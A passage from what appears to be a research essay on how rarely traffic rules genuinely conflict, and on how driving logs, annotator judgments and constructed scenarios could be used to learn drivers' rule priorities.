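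One could avoid this by discarding the ordinary events, but which events are ordinary depends on what one wants to learn. Liu and Feng explain that learning to avoid crashes requires recordings of near misses as well as crashes. Even in a recording of a crash, the part before anything went wrong may contain no useful information. For learning rule priorities, the critical events are genuine conflicts, including harmless ones like the van, while a fatal crash in which the driver was asleep is useless.

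If the driver makes no errors, her conflict-free drives add neither noise nor information about her priorities, so a million of them plus 30 conflicts are no more informative than the 30 conflicts alone.

### How often drivers break rules

Violations are easier to count than conflicts because they depend only on what the driver did, not on what else she could have done. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) counts violations of two rules in the Waymo Open Motion dataset, which contains 103,354 recordings of 20 seconds each from six American cities.

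For safe distance, they used the three-second rule, which requires drivers to stay at least as far behind the car ahead as they travel in three seconds. The score is the actual gap divided by the required gap, capped at 1. For example, a car going 15 m/s should leave 45 m, so a gap of 30 m scores 0.67. For speed, they divided the limit by the car's speed, so a car going 50 km/h where the limit is 45 scores 0.9. Unlike the violation scores used so far, these scores are highest when the driver keeps the rule.

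The average score, which reflects the degree of compliance rather than the share of drivers who complied, was 0.867 for distance and 0.967 for speed. More than half of drivers kept strictly to the distance rule, and almost 80 percent scored at least 0.75. Drivers kept strictly to the speed limit more than 60 percent of the time, and speed scores below 0.75 were rare. Bogdoll and colleagues conclude that drivers usually go no more than 25 percent over the limit, but a score of 0.75 corresponds to a speed one third over it.

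These rates also depend on which cars are excluded. To leave out parked cars and traffic jams, Bogdoll and colleagues dropped cars slower than 5 km/h from the distance calculation and cars slower than 80 percent of the limit from the speed calculation. The speed filter removes only cars under the speed limit, so compliance among all moving cars must be higher than the reported figure. The dataset also contains perception errors, mostly cars that appear to overlap, which add false cases to the worst distance violations.

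Most of these violations probably didn't involve a conflict. A driver who slows down obeys the speed limit and, before long, the distance rule too, so these two rules rarely conflict. Some distance violations are temporarily unavoidable. If another car pulls in 20 m ahead of a driver going 15 m/s and she slows gently to 13 m/s, she needs a gap of 39 m, which takes almost ten seconds to open. But this involves only one rule, so it doesn't help to rank the rules.

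Bogdoll and colleagues write that people bend rules to keep traffic flowing or to react to special situations, and some of these cases may well be genuine conflicts. The study can't identify them because it measures compliance over a whole recording or dataset, which they call global conformity. Local conformity, which depends on the situation that led to the violation, would be more useful for learning priorities.

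Violation rates set an upper limit on the rate of conflicts. A driver who kept every rule on the list from start to finish faced no genuine conflict, since it was possible to keep them all. So the drivers who faced a conflict can't outnumber those who broke at least one rule. This limit is too high to be of much use, because almost half of drivers broke the distance rule.

None of these studies counts genuine conflicts directly. Doing so would require fixing the list of rules, their thresholds and the starting moment, then checking for each violation whether the driver could have followed every rule.

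### What people mean by a dilemma

People have also long disputed whether self-driving cars will face dilemmas at all. In a 2016 paper, annotated in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan claim that some crashes will force these cars to choose between unavoidable harms. A car might have to kill a passerby to save several pedestrians, or sacrifice its own passenger.

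Critics reply that this practically never happens. Anthony and De Freitas (2019), in *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, write that there is no evidence of human drivers facing an instant choice between two fatal outcomes with no alternative. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) argues that such a driver would have to see a fatal collision coming in time to consider other paths, have only one other path, which also ends in a fatal collision, and still be able to steer onto it. The article adds that we never see such collisions in the news or in court decisions. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a report can describe what a car hit without mentioning what it would have hit on another path.

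De Freitas and his co-authors also object that trolley cases are difficult to detect and too hard to respond to, as Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues summarize in their review *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*. Anthony and De Freitas doubt that a car could make out personal details of the people in front of it, let alone their professions. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (2023) points out that the Moral Machine, an online experiment with trolley dilemmas, instead assumed that the car recognizes everyone with complete certainty.

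*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) restates a similar argument about responding, made by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A car slow enough to make a meaningful decision can usually avoid the dilemma, and a car too fast to avoid it has too little control to carry out a decision. The argument is right about the extremes, but at some speeds in between, a car can't stop in time and can still steer. If an obstacle appears 20 m ahead, a car going 30 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² stops within 5 m. At 100 km/h it can't stop in time, but it takes 0.7 seconds to reach the obstacle and can move almost 2 m sideways if it uses all its grip for steering. The real sideways distance is smaller because this ignores reaction time and steering delay, but even a meter can be enough to change what the car hits.

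Other researchers use "dilemma" for much more common situations. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, agrees that most drivers can't recall ever having made a life-or-death decision, but argues that ethical decisions seem rare only if one looks for matters of life and death. A driver who swerves around a jaywalker takes on a small risk to protect someone else. Cars also distribute risk during uneventful driving, through their position in the lane and the room they leave for pedestrians. Goodall describes a patent in which a car between a large truck and a small car moves away from the truck and toward the small car. Over millions of miles, this would mean slightly fewer crashes for truck drivers than for drivers of small cars.

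He takes another example from a Google patent. A car is waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic light, and it could move into the left lane to see better. The patent lists what might go wrong and multiplies the badness of each event by its probability. For example, a collision with an oncoming vehicle has a badness of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 percent, which gives a penalty of 2. The penalties add up to 8 if the car is going straight and 58 if it needs to turn right at the light. The car should move if a better view is worth more than the total penalty.

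In terms of rules and violation scores, the two sides are talking about different things. Keeling defines a trolley case as one in which the car has exactly two options, knows the outcome of each, affects at least two parties either way, and cannot satisfy the interests of all of them. The last condition is close to the definition of a genuine conflict, with interests in place of rules. The other conditions make trolley cases much rarer than genuine conflicts. The driver behind the van, for example, has more than two options, can wait without anyone dying, and doesn't know whether the oncoming lane will stay empty.

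Goodall's examples are closer to the trade-off between comfort and progress. A car that moves 20 cm toward its right-hand neighbor shifts some risk from one driver to another, but it may still follow every rule if the clearance rule only requires a meter on each side. Such trade-offs can happen on every drive without any genuine conflict. So even if trolley cases hardly ever happen, as the critics say, and drivers trade off risks all the time, as Goodall says, we learn little from either claim about how often rules conflict.

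Some cases fall in between. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (2019) recommends studying more likely dilemmas, such as how aggressively a car should maneuver in heavy traffic or whether it should speed for a passenger with a serious medical condition. In the second case, the rules genuinely conflict if one requires reaching the hospital within 15 minutes and the drive takes 20 at the legal speed.

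Even the critics accept that cars need some priorities. Anthony and De Freitas write that cars may learn to put avoiding pedestrians ahead of avoiding parked cars. In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) want to change the premises of driverless dilemmas but still use them to diagnose behavior. They also want to include tests of common sense in driving when testing a car on the rules of the road.

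Keeling grants for the sake of argument that self-driving cars will never face a trolley case, but maintains that such cases are still relevant. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which is useful although no real gas is ideal. In his view, trolley cases can show which properties of an action matter morally, such as whether the car kills someone or lets them die, and those properties also occur in ordinary crashes. His argument supports asking people about dilemmas but does not imply that driving logs will contain them.

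In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) writes that trolley-style cases may be exceedingly rare. A machine learning system's training data may include too few crashes for it to learn what to do in one, and a morally difficult crash may have no obviously correct answer to train it on. A system that learns rule priorities from people avoids the second problem, because its task is to predict what a person would do, but it still needs examples of people acting in such cases.

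### Everyday conduct outside the car

Outside of driving, the evidence on frequency comes mostly from asking people. In *Morality in Everyday Life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) messaged 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their smartphones five times a day for three days, asking each time whether they had done, experienced, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. Participants answered yes about 29 percent of the time. At that rate, a 16-hour waking day would include four or five hours with such an event.

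Moral events are common, but most of them need not involve conflict. Someone can return a lost wallet without breaking a rule, and someone who lies to look good breaks a rule when no other rule requires it. The count also includes events people only heard about, but it may miss conflicts that people resolve without noticing, such as cutting a conversation short to catch a train. The participants had also volunteered to be interrupted, and they decided for themselves what was moral enough to report.

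Internet posts contain more actual conflicts. In *A Large-Scale Investigation of Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Yudkin and colleagues (2025) analyzed 369,161 posts and 11 million comments from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The most common dilemmas were about what people owe each other in relationships. To check whether the results held beyond Reddit, they also surveyed a representative sample of 510 Americans.

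People post dilemmas on a forum when they feel unsure or when someone has complained. If two friends agree at once that a sick child is more important than a dinner invitation, neither will ask strangers about it. The posts therefore overrepresent disputed priorities and contain few that everybody shares, although a household robot needs to know both. Each post is also one person's account, and it may leave out an option that would have avoided the problem. Most importantly, we can't calculate how often rules conflict from a collection of dilemmas, because it doesn't record the hours of ordinary life in which the writers had nothing to post about.

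### How foresight keeps conflicts out of recordings

Serious conflicts are probably rare in recordings partly because people anticipate and avoid them. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) makes this point about automated cars in its headline. It also applies to human drivers, who make many small decisions before anything happens. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* similarly describes driving as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty rather than a single choice.

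Suppose a driver sees children playing beside the road and slows from 50 to 30 km/h. A child then runs out 20 m ahead of her. If she reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s², she stops after about 13 m. At 50 km/h she would have needed about 28 m and would have had to hit the child or swerve over the center line. The recording shows a car that slowed down and then stopped. Every rule has a violation score of zero, and the conflict between the rules against hitting people and crossing the center line never appears.

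Slowing down gives some information about her priorities, but not about their order. It adds 4.8 seconds to her trip over 100 m. If the chance of a child running out was 1 in 1,000, and she weighs outcomes by their probability, then she must consider the conflict at least as bad as a delay of 4,800 seconds, or 80 minutes. In a conflict she would choose the less bad option, so she must consider both options at least that bad. But the calculation is the same whichever option she considers worse.

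People also avoid rule conflicts outside of traffic. Someone who checks her calendar before accepting an invitation avoids having to choose which of two promises to break. A robot that watched her for a year would see her keep all her promises, but it would not learn which ones matter most to her.

Foresight also affects which conflicts remain in a log. People have the strongest reason to avoid the worst conflicts, so those that remain will tend to be minor, like the van, or sudden, like the falling motorcyclist. Others will come from people who didn't look ahead. Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* attributes most of today's crashes at least partly to poor decisions by human drivers, such as speeding, drinking or texting. These drivers' last-second actions may reflect panic more than priorities. Even a complete set of the genuine conflicts in a log would not be a fair sample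 of the ones a driver might face.

Machines that can't look far ahead face more rule conflicts. Robohub's article points out that automatic emergency braking and steering systems engage just before a crash, when the human driver has failed to act, so they could conceivably face the dilemmas that people imagine for self-driving cars. By the time such a system engages, it is often too late to keep every rule. It therefore needs rule priorities more often than the driver does, although engineers have the most recordings of ordinary human driving.

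### How many pairs of rules a log would cover

Suppose a log has 100,000 scenes and 0.03 percent of them are genuine conflicts. That percentage is Waymo's figure for rare scenarios, not a conflict rate, and is used here only as an illustration. The log would then contain 30 conflicts from which to learn a ranking of, say, 14 rules, which form 14 × 13/2 = 91 pairs.

If each conflict involves one pair of rules, and all pairs are equally likely, the probability that a given pair never comes up is (90/91)^30, or about 72 percent. On average, 65 pairs never appear in the log and 26 do, 22 of them exactly once. One observation shows the order of two rules only if priorities are strict and the driver makes no errors.

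Of the 91 pairs, a learner needs only the 13 that are neighbors in the ranking. It needs all 13 because no chain of other comparisons can settle the order of two neighbors. Nobody can identify these pairs beforehand without already knowing most of the ranking.

On average, 30 conflicts cover fewer than four of the 13 pairs, and the chance that they cover all 13 is below one in ten million. Covering all 13 would take about 290 conflicts on average, which at the same rate means almost a million scenes.

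Real conflicts will not be spread evenly across the pairs of rules. If half of the 30 conflicts involve cars passing parked vans, only 15 remain for the other 90 pairs, and the proportion of all pairs that never come up rises to about 84 percent. Any other unevenness also increases the expected number of missing pairs.

However, some pairs may not need an order. The speed limit and the safe distance hardly ever conflict, so it doesn't matter much which ranks higher. If only 40 of the 91 pairs can conflict, and each of the 30 conflicts is equally likely to involve any of those 40, then on average 47 percent of the 40 never come up.

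The conflict rate makes a bigger difference. At 0.3 percent, the same log would have 300 conflicts, and only about three of the 91 pairs would be missing. We can't determine from crash statistics or violation rates which of the two conflict rates is more accurate.

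## Finding conflicts in driving logs and everyday recordings

To count the rule conflicts in a log, or to learn from them, someone first has to find them. Nobody can watch millions of miles of driving, so software has to do most of the searching. In principle, this takes six steps:

1. Cut the log into scenes.
2. Compute a violation score for every rule in every scene.
3. Keep the scenes in which the driver broke at least one rule.
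4. In each of these, search for a trajectory that the car could have driven and that keeps every rule.
5. If there is none, label the scene a genuine conflict.
6. Record which rules the driver broke and which she kept.

The first three steps are routine, and some systems do part of the sixth. The fourth step separates conflicts from carelessness, but the mining systems that researchers at Waymo, Motional and NVIDIA published in 2025 and 2026 don't include it. The fourth and fifth steps have so far only been proposed.

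If the scores are right, the third step discards no conflicts, because a driver in a genuine conflict always breaks some rule.

### What goes wrong with scenes and scores

The third step leaves many scenes to check. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined how recorded human drives score on EPDMS, a widely used measure of driving quality. EPDMS multiplies four safety scores (for collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and traffic lights) by a weighted average of five others, which include progress and lane keeping. The drivers scored almost perfectly on safety but averaged only 0.90 on lane keeping in one part of the data and 0.87 in the other. Each scene scores 0 or 1 on lane keeping, so the drivers broke this rule in 10 to 13 percent of the scenes.

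Few of these violations can have been conflicts, partly because of how EPDMS defines the rule. A car breaks it by staying more than 0.5 m from the center of its lane for more than two seconds. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide can therefore break the rule with almost 35 cm left between its side and the line. But a car that swerves across the line and returns within two seconds doesn't break it. Studying the rule "never cross the solid line" requires a different score.

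Rules missing from the list also cause errors. EPDMS covers traffic lights, but Song and colleagues note that it may favor a trajectory that ignores a stop sign. Without a stop-sign rule, a driver who stops at the sign seems to lose progress for no reason, which looks like an unforced violation. If she rolls through the sign to make way for an ambulance, she breaks no rule on the list, so the third step discards a real conflict.

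Errors in the recording or the map can also make a car appear to break a rule when it didn't. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turns dashcam videos of roadwork into scenes for a driving simulator. It reconstructs the car's path to within about 10 cm, but the car's position on the map may be off by 3 to 9 m, enough to place a car that stayed in its lane on the wrong side of the road.

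Ghosh and colleagues replay each recorded drive in the simulator to check the reconstruction. Because the drivers got through without incident, the researchers assume that lost points probably come from errors in the reconstruction or the map. Only 2,201 of 4,244 scenes score above 90 out of 100. Someone searching for conflicts would interpret the same lost points as broken rules, and each interpretation is sometimes wrong. In one scene, the driver crosses a double yellow line in a work zone, which could well be a genuine conflict. The researchers acknowledge that a low score doesn't make a scene invalid. Even drives recorded by well-instrumented cars average only 85 on a set of difficult scenes.

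Scenes can also be too short. In the van scene, the driver breaks the progress rule if she hasn't passed the van within 30 seconds. Most of the published clips last 20 seconds, and EPDMS typically covers only the next four seconds. A driver who crosses the line breaks a rule within the clip, but a driver who waits doesn't, so the third step keeps the clip of the driver who crosses and discards the clip of the driver who waits.

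### Searching for a trajectory that keeps every rule

A planner is software that searches for a good trajectory. If the rules and the recording are right, success proves there was no conflict, but a failed search may mean only that the planner isn't good enough.

Current planners often aren't good enough to find conflicts reliably. Ghosh and colleagues tested several of them on the 2,201 work-zone scenes in which the human's recorded drive scored above 90. The best planner averaged 57.5, and those that relied entirely on machine learning averaged between 17.7 and 32.7. They often failed to make the lane changes that the cones required. A search that relied on such a planner would label many scenes as conflicts even though an ordinary driver had handled them without breaking a rule.

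A planner that is more capable than a human driver can also miss conflicts. If a child runs out 20 m ahead of a car going 50 km/h, a planner that brakes without delay stops within 14 m and finds no conflict, although a human driver couldn't have stopped in time. The planner therefore needs a realistic reaction time. It also shouldn't have access to later parts of the recording, because it could then move into the oncoming lane just before a gap that no driver could have foreseen.

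Reachability analysis computes a region that is certain to contain every position the car could reach by a given time, rather than looking for one good trajectory. If every position in that region breaks a rule, the conflict is genuine. For example, suppose a car going 50 km/h is 10 m behind a parked van. Even if it brakes at 7 m/s², it travels 10.4 m in the next second, so by then it must have either hit the van or left its lane.

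For safety, such a region is usually made somewhat too large, so a rule-keeping position inside it doesn't prove that the car could have got there. Reachability analysis can prove that there was a conflict, while a planner can prove that there was none. Using both would sort the scenes into conflicts, non-conflicts and undecided cases. The undecided cases are worth reporting separately, because forcing them into either group would change the conflict rate by an unknown amount.

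The result also depends on when the search starts, since a driver who could have stopped two seconds ago may no longer be able to. A researcher could run the search from several starting times, say every half second, and record the last one from which the driver could still have followed every rule. Conflicts that existed three seconds before the violation could then be counted separately from those that arose in the last half second. Two teams that cut the same log differently would also get comparable numbers.

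Song and colleagues could do a crude version of the fourth step with the data they already have. They have scored a large fixed collection of trajectories on every EPDMS rule, and they compare each human trajectory with one from the collection. They could also check whether any trajectory in the collection gets a perfect score in the scene. If one does, the EPDMS rules didn't conflict there.

### What Waymo and Motional search for

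*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched its logs for rare scenes by combining hand-written criteria with multimodal language models, which can interpret images. The scenes were sorted into 11 categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, debris, special vehicles, maneuvers on single-lane roads, maneuvers on multi-lane roads, "spotlight" (hand-picked scenes), and "others".

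This search is the source of the 0.03 percent figure that Xiong and colleagues cite. The figure is the share of 11 categories of rare scenarios, which are much broader than the flocks of birds they give as an example. In a case study of 6,391,012 miles, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.108 percent. Human reviewers kept 30 percent of those, or 0.032 percent of the total, slightly more than the "less than 0.03%" in the abstract.

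The figure is a share of miles, so it understates how much time cars spend in slow scenes, such as driving slowly past roadwork. It also leaves out any scenes the criteria missed. Most importantly, the criteria describe rare or difficult situations, and many of these involve no conflict between rules.

| Waymo's criterion | Do rules conflict? | Does it depend on what the car did? |
|---|---|---|
| A cyclist loses control nearby | Only if the car can't stop or keep clear within its lane | No |
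| An animal is on the road | Rarely, because the car can slow down | No |
| The car edges past something blocking its lane | Often, if the line beside it is solid | Yes |
| The car overtakes on a narrow single-lane road | Often | Yes |
| The car merges on a freeway | Rarely | Yes |

Another problem is that the 4,021 published segments mix manual driving with driving by Waymo's software. Segments driven by the software can still contain conflicts, but how the car resolved them reflects Waymo's engineering, not a human driver's priorities.

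Waymo's human ratings might help to find conflicts. In each of 479 segments, trained raters picked three possible trajectories and scored them from 0 to 10, starting at 10 and subtracting 2 for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for each instance of unnecessary braking or inefficiency. At least one of the three had to be a good choice. If even the best one lost points, there may have been no way to follow every rule. At one busy intersection, for example, the best trajectory scored 8. But the raters chose from fewer than a dozen candidates, so a better trajectory may have existed.

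The ratings are less useful for learning priorities, because Waymo's scoring guide already specifies them. It deducts as much for a safety problem as for a legal one, and twice as much for either as for an inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when several problems occur together, but otherwise a learner trained on these scores would mostly recover the guide's weights.

The raters also marked a critical moment in each scene. They were told to find the earliest moment when the event is visible, but to choose a frame where the car has already begun to react. Starting the fourth step at that moment would produce more conflicts than starting it two seconds earlier.

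Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, left more of the search to a model. They cut driving logs from Motional, a self-driving car company, into 30-second clips. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used the front-camera video to rate each clip from 1 for ordinary driving to 10 for very rare or challenging situations. Human experts reviewed every clip that scored at least 5 and confirmed 81.72 percent of them. The dataset has 20,000 clips, each trimmed to 20 seconds around the moment when the driver had to decide.

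A high score indicates difficulty, which isn't the same as conflict. Driving through heavy rain may be difficult, but the driver can keep every rule by going slowly, while the van scene might not score 5 because nothing about it is unusual. We also can't get a rate from the 20,000 clips, because Motional's engineers had filtered the logs before the search began.

Huang and colleagues add something close to the fourth step after the clips have passed review. For certain moments in a clip, they label other actions the car could have taken, such as braking or changing lanes, as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. If no alternative is safe and the driver's action broke a rule, the scene is a good candidate for a genuine conflict. However, "unsafe" covers both likely collisions and traffic violations, so the label doesn't show which rule an alternative would break. A model writes the labels, and experts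 then correct them. The experts agreed with 76.11 percent of the model's original labels.

Xiong and colleagues instead search for dangerous scenes, using software that predicts how risky a scene will become from what has happened so far. On one dataset, the software ranked a dangerous scene above a harmless one about 79 percent of the time. But dangerous scenes, like rare ones, don't necessarily involve a rule conflict.

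### Most alarms would be false

As an illustration, suppose that 0.03 percent of scenes are genuine conflicts, and that a detector finds 95 percent of them and correctly rejects 99 percent of all other scenes.

| In a million scenes | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine conflicts | 300 | 285 |
| Other scenes | 999,700 | 9,997 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,282 |

Only 285 of the 10,282 alarms, or 2.8 percent, are correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to reject about 99.97 percent of scenes without a conflict. If conflicts were ten times as common, 22 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

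It is still useful, because reviewers watch about 10,000 scenes instead of a million. At 20 seconds per scene, that is 57 hours of video instead of 5,556. But a learner that treats every alarm as a conflict would learn mostly from scenes in which the driver could have kept every rule.

Human review improves the result, but probably less than one would hope. If the reviewers are as accurate as the detector and make independent errors, 73 percent of the scenes they confirm are conflicts. In practice, their errors won't be independent. For example, a faulty map that puts the car on the wrong side of the road can mislead both the reviewer and the detector.

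By the same arithmetic, the share of correct alarms depends on how common the target is in the data, so Waymo's 30 percent and Motional's 82 percent are weak evidence about which search is better. For the detector above, 82 percent of alarms would be correct if the target made up about 4.5 percent of the scenes, which filtering the logs beforehand could achieve. The two teams also searched for different things, and Motional's experts were checking a model's judgments, which are easier to accept than to overturn.

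### Asking people whether the driver was right

People can judge whether a violation was necessary when software can't. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) started with more than 300,000 20-second clips and kept the segments in which the human driver scored badly on EPDMS rules. They then asked people whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. From 10,732 segments they extracted 33,577 short windows, of which only 15.3 percent showed unreasonable driving.

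So people excused most of the rule violations. In one case, a driver crossed a double yellow line to get around a stopped truck. In another, the driver moved right within his lane to keep away from a barrier. The first may well be a genuine conflict, but the second breaks only an overly strict version of the lane rule. People didn't excuse other violations, such as running a red light or cutting through the opposite lane on a left turn.

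But whether a violation was reasonable is a separate question from whether it was unavoidable. It may be reasonable to cross the line around a truck that would have moved in five seconds, even if the driver could have kept every rule by waiting. A driver who speeds toward a blocked lane and has to swerve at the last moment may be in a genuine conflict, though few people would call her driving reasonable. In one of the unreasonable cases, the driver may have had to cross the line, but he stayed in the opposite lane longer than he needed to.

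Sun and colleagues then use these judgments in a way that erases the conflicts. If people call a drive reasonable although it scores badly on a rule, they infer that the rule is probably irrelevant in that scene and train their software to ignore it in similar scenes. This seems right for the barrier. But a driver who crosses a double yellow line still has a reason to cross it by as little as possible, and that reason is lost if the rule is ignored. For learning priorities, the sixth step should record that progress took priority over lane keeping, rather than that lane keeping didn't apply.

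Song and colleagues' 5,730 pairs of trajectories show more directly which rule takes priority. Each pair combines a human's trajectory with an alternative from their fixed collection. In some pairs, the human left the center of the lane and made good progress, while the alternative kept to the lane and made less. They also included pairs in which the human kept to the lane and the alternative made more progress by leaving it. In the rest, the only difference is that the human made less progress.

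One of the researchers judged all 1,166 pairs in the test set. He preferred the human's trajectory in 608 of the 663 pairs that traded lane keeping against progress, or 92 percent. According to Song and colleagues, he did so both when the human had left the lane and when the human had stayed in it. No fixed order of the two rules would produce this pattern. His choices must have depended on something else in the scenes, such as whether a parked car was in the way. A real driver's path may also simply look more natural than one from a fixed collection.

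In 304 (60 percent) of the other 503 pairs, the annotator preferred the slower human trajectory, although the faster one had a perfect score on every rule except progress. The human may have slowed down out of courtesy or caution, which EPDMS doesn't score. A search for conflicts using the same rules would label the slower driving an unforced loss of progress.

Sun and colleagues re-examined these pairs and found many nearly equivalent. In a typical case, one car creeps forward and the other stands still, and both are fine. They removed such pairs, leaving 862 of the 1,166 test pairs and 3,597 of the 4,564 training pairs. Song and colleagues had already discarded the pairs they found too ambiguous, so even researchers who work closely together (Sun also co-wrote *DriveCritic*) can disagree on what counts as a clear preference.

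They argue that forcing a choice between near-equivalent trajectories adds noise. In the Boltzmann model, people choose the better of two trajectories only 52.5 percent of the time if their costs differ by 0.1, so a single answer is almost random. If the answers for the 304 removed test pairs were completely random, even a perfect model of the annotator's priorities would agree with only about 87 percent of the original labels. A learner that assumes a strict order would do worse, because it treats every answer as proof that one rule outranks another.

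However, the removed labels don't look random. Sun and colleagues report that a simple measure, which picks whichever trajectory is closer to the human's, matches 70.53 percent of the remaining labels. One trajectory in each pair is the human's own, so this measure should always pick it. The annotator therefore preferred the human's trajectory in 608 of the remaining 862 pairs, compared with 912 of the original 1,166. This means the annotator had preferred it in all 304 removed pairs, whereas random labels would have favored it in about half.

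There are also exactly 304 progress-only pairs in which the annotator preferred the slower human. If these are the same pairs, the annotator preferred the faster trajectory in every remaining progress-only pair. A learner would then learn from these pairs that more progress is always better, even though the annotator had preferred less progress in most cases. It would be safer to let people answer "no preference" and keep the pair than to remove it after seeing which side they chose.

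### Video of everyday life

Outside of traffic, the second step is already a problem, because nobody has a formula for how badly someone violates politeness. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) therefore relies on models and people to describe the conflicts. This benchmark tests whether models that interpret video understand social norms, using clips from Ego4D, a large collection of everyday activities filmed with wearable cameras. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and helping would be cooperative but less safe than keeping one's distance.

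They first sample clips for variety, covering each combination of setting and activity, so the clips don't have to contain a conflict. For each clip, a model then writes one suitable next action and three alternatives, each with a justification. The fifth option is "none". The model writes the alternatives by changing details of the situation, so a wrong answer might be right in a slightly different scene.

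Models next filter out actions that make no sense and questions that they can answer without seeing the video. Two people then check the best action and justification, correct them where necessary and mark which other actions would be acceptable. The researchers settle disagreements. These steps remove 58.3 percent of the initial samples and leave 1,853 questions about 1,077 videos.

We can't infer from these numbers how often norms conflict in everyday life. A model wrote the options, so it helped determine whether there was a conflict. The first filter may also remove the clearest cases. If everyone knows that a person should interrupt a conversation to report a fire, a model can answer the question without the video, and the filter drops the question.

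Because people had to agree on the answers, the benchmark also contains mostly conflicts with an accepted answer, unlike the Reddit forum, where many dilemmas are disputed. People who took the finished test chose the expected action and justification 92.4 percent of the time. However, all the annotators were from the United States, and the accepted answer may be different elsewhere.

The labels also record what the annotators thought the camera wearer should do, which may differ from what the wearer did. In this respect, the benchmark is closer to a collection of posed dilemmas than to a record of behavior. To learn from the behavior itself, researchers would have to stop each clip before the decision, identify the competing norms from the footage up to that point alone, and then check what the wearer did next.

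### Choosing clips by what the driver did

A search for drivers who crossed a solid line is easy to run and finds many interesting scenes, but it leaves out the drivers who waited. The results therefore make drivers seem much more willing to cross than they are.

Suppose 1,000 drivers come up behind a parked van, and 300 cross the line while 700 wait. If the software selects only crossings, every driver in its clips crosses. The clips can also be biased when the software finds some of the waits. If it finds 90 percent of the crossings but only 10 percent of the waits, it returns 270 crossings and 70 waits, so 79 percent of drivers seem to cross when only 30 percent did.

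In the Boltzmann model, we can express this as an error in the weights. The difference in cost between two options is the logarithm of the odds with which drivers choose them. The true odds are 700 to 300 in favor of waiting, so the cost of crossing is 0.85 higher. In the clips, the odds are 270 to 70 in favor of crossing, so its cost seems 1.35 lower. The error is 2.2, the logarithm of 90/10. It depends only on how much more easily the software finds one choice than the other, so a larger driving log doesn't reduce it.

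Several of the published searches can miss some conflicts because they select recordings by what the car did. Huang and colleagues keep a clip only if the unusual event changed the car's behavior, for example by making it brake or change lanes. This excludes a driver who passes a wobbling cyclist at the same speed, even if she considered moving over and decided against it. Waymo's criterion for edging past an obstacle similarly excludes a car that stays behind the obstacle.

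The selection by Sun and colleagues may miss a driver who waits behind the van and keep one who pulls out, although it looks safer because a driver can score badly either by leaving the lane or by losing progress. EPDMS measures progress against a reference planner, and Song and colleagues explain that it ignores progress if the planner itself advances less than 5 m. The planner tends to follow the center of the lane, so it would probably stop behind the van too. A driver who waits right behind the van would then lose no points for progress, while one who pulls out could lose points for lane keeping.

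To avoid the bias, the software has to select scenes by the situation before the driver chose. In the van example, it could keep every clip in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle in its lane with a solid line beside it, whatever happens next. The software by Xiong and colleagues does roughly this for danger, since it ranks scenes using only the past.

Ding and Zhao (2024), in *Critical Example Mining for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction using Flow-based Generative Models*, distinguish unusual situations from unexpected behavior. They estimate how unusual a freeway trajectory is over its first three seconds and over all eight. A trajectory that starts normally but is unusual as a whole counts as hard to predict. This selects drivers who did something unexpected, such as braking suddenly or abandoning a lane change. The score for the first three seconds selects unusual situations instead,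 and is the better model for a conflict search. Such a search would still need information about the rules, because the features in the paper are only the speeds, accelerations and gaps of nearby cars.

If a search depends on the driver's choice, the researchers can sometimes correct for it afterwards. They could watch a random sample of all the scenes with a parked van and measure how often the software finds each choice. With detection rates of 90 percent for crossings and 10 percent for waits, they would divide the number of crossings in the clips by 0.9 and the number of waits by 0.1, which recovers the original 300 and 700. But if the software keeps only crossings, there are no waits to scale up, and the researchers can't tell from the clips how many drivers waited.

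## Constructing scenarios in which rules conflict

Researchers who can't find enough rule conflicts in recordings can construct them. A search of recordings finds drivers who cross the line more easily than it finds drivers who wait. Constructed scenarios avoid this bias because the researcher fixes the situation before anyone makes a choice. They can also cover every pair of rules that can conflict, including the many that a log would miss.

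Whoever builds a scenario has to make sure that the rules really conflict. Respondents are also watching or reading rather than driving, so they may not do on the road what they say in the study.

| Method | Starts from | Produces | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by hand | Simulated traffic scenes | Pairs of videos to compare | The options differ on several rules at once |
| Composition | The text of traffic rules | Questions with a fixed answer | Two rules apply together, but a driver can keep both |
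| Search in a simulator | Scenes written as programs | Drives that break rules | The driver was bad and the rules didn't conflict |
| Controlled variation | A list of features or values | Families of similar dilemmas | Unrealistic certainty or loaded wording |

### Choosing trade-offs by hand

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) collected the human preferences that Chang and colleagues later used to test their rankings. They drew some traffic scenes by hand, generated many more with a simulator, and picked scenes that would show trade-offs between driving rules. This gave them 92 scenarios and 576 traversals, or about six per scenario. Each traversal is a different way of driving the same car through a scenario.

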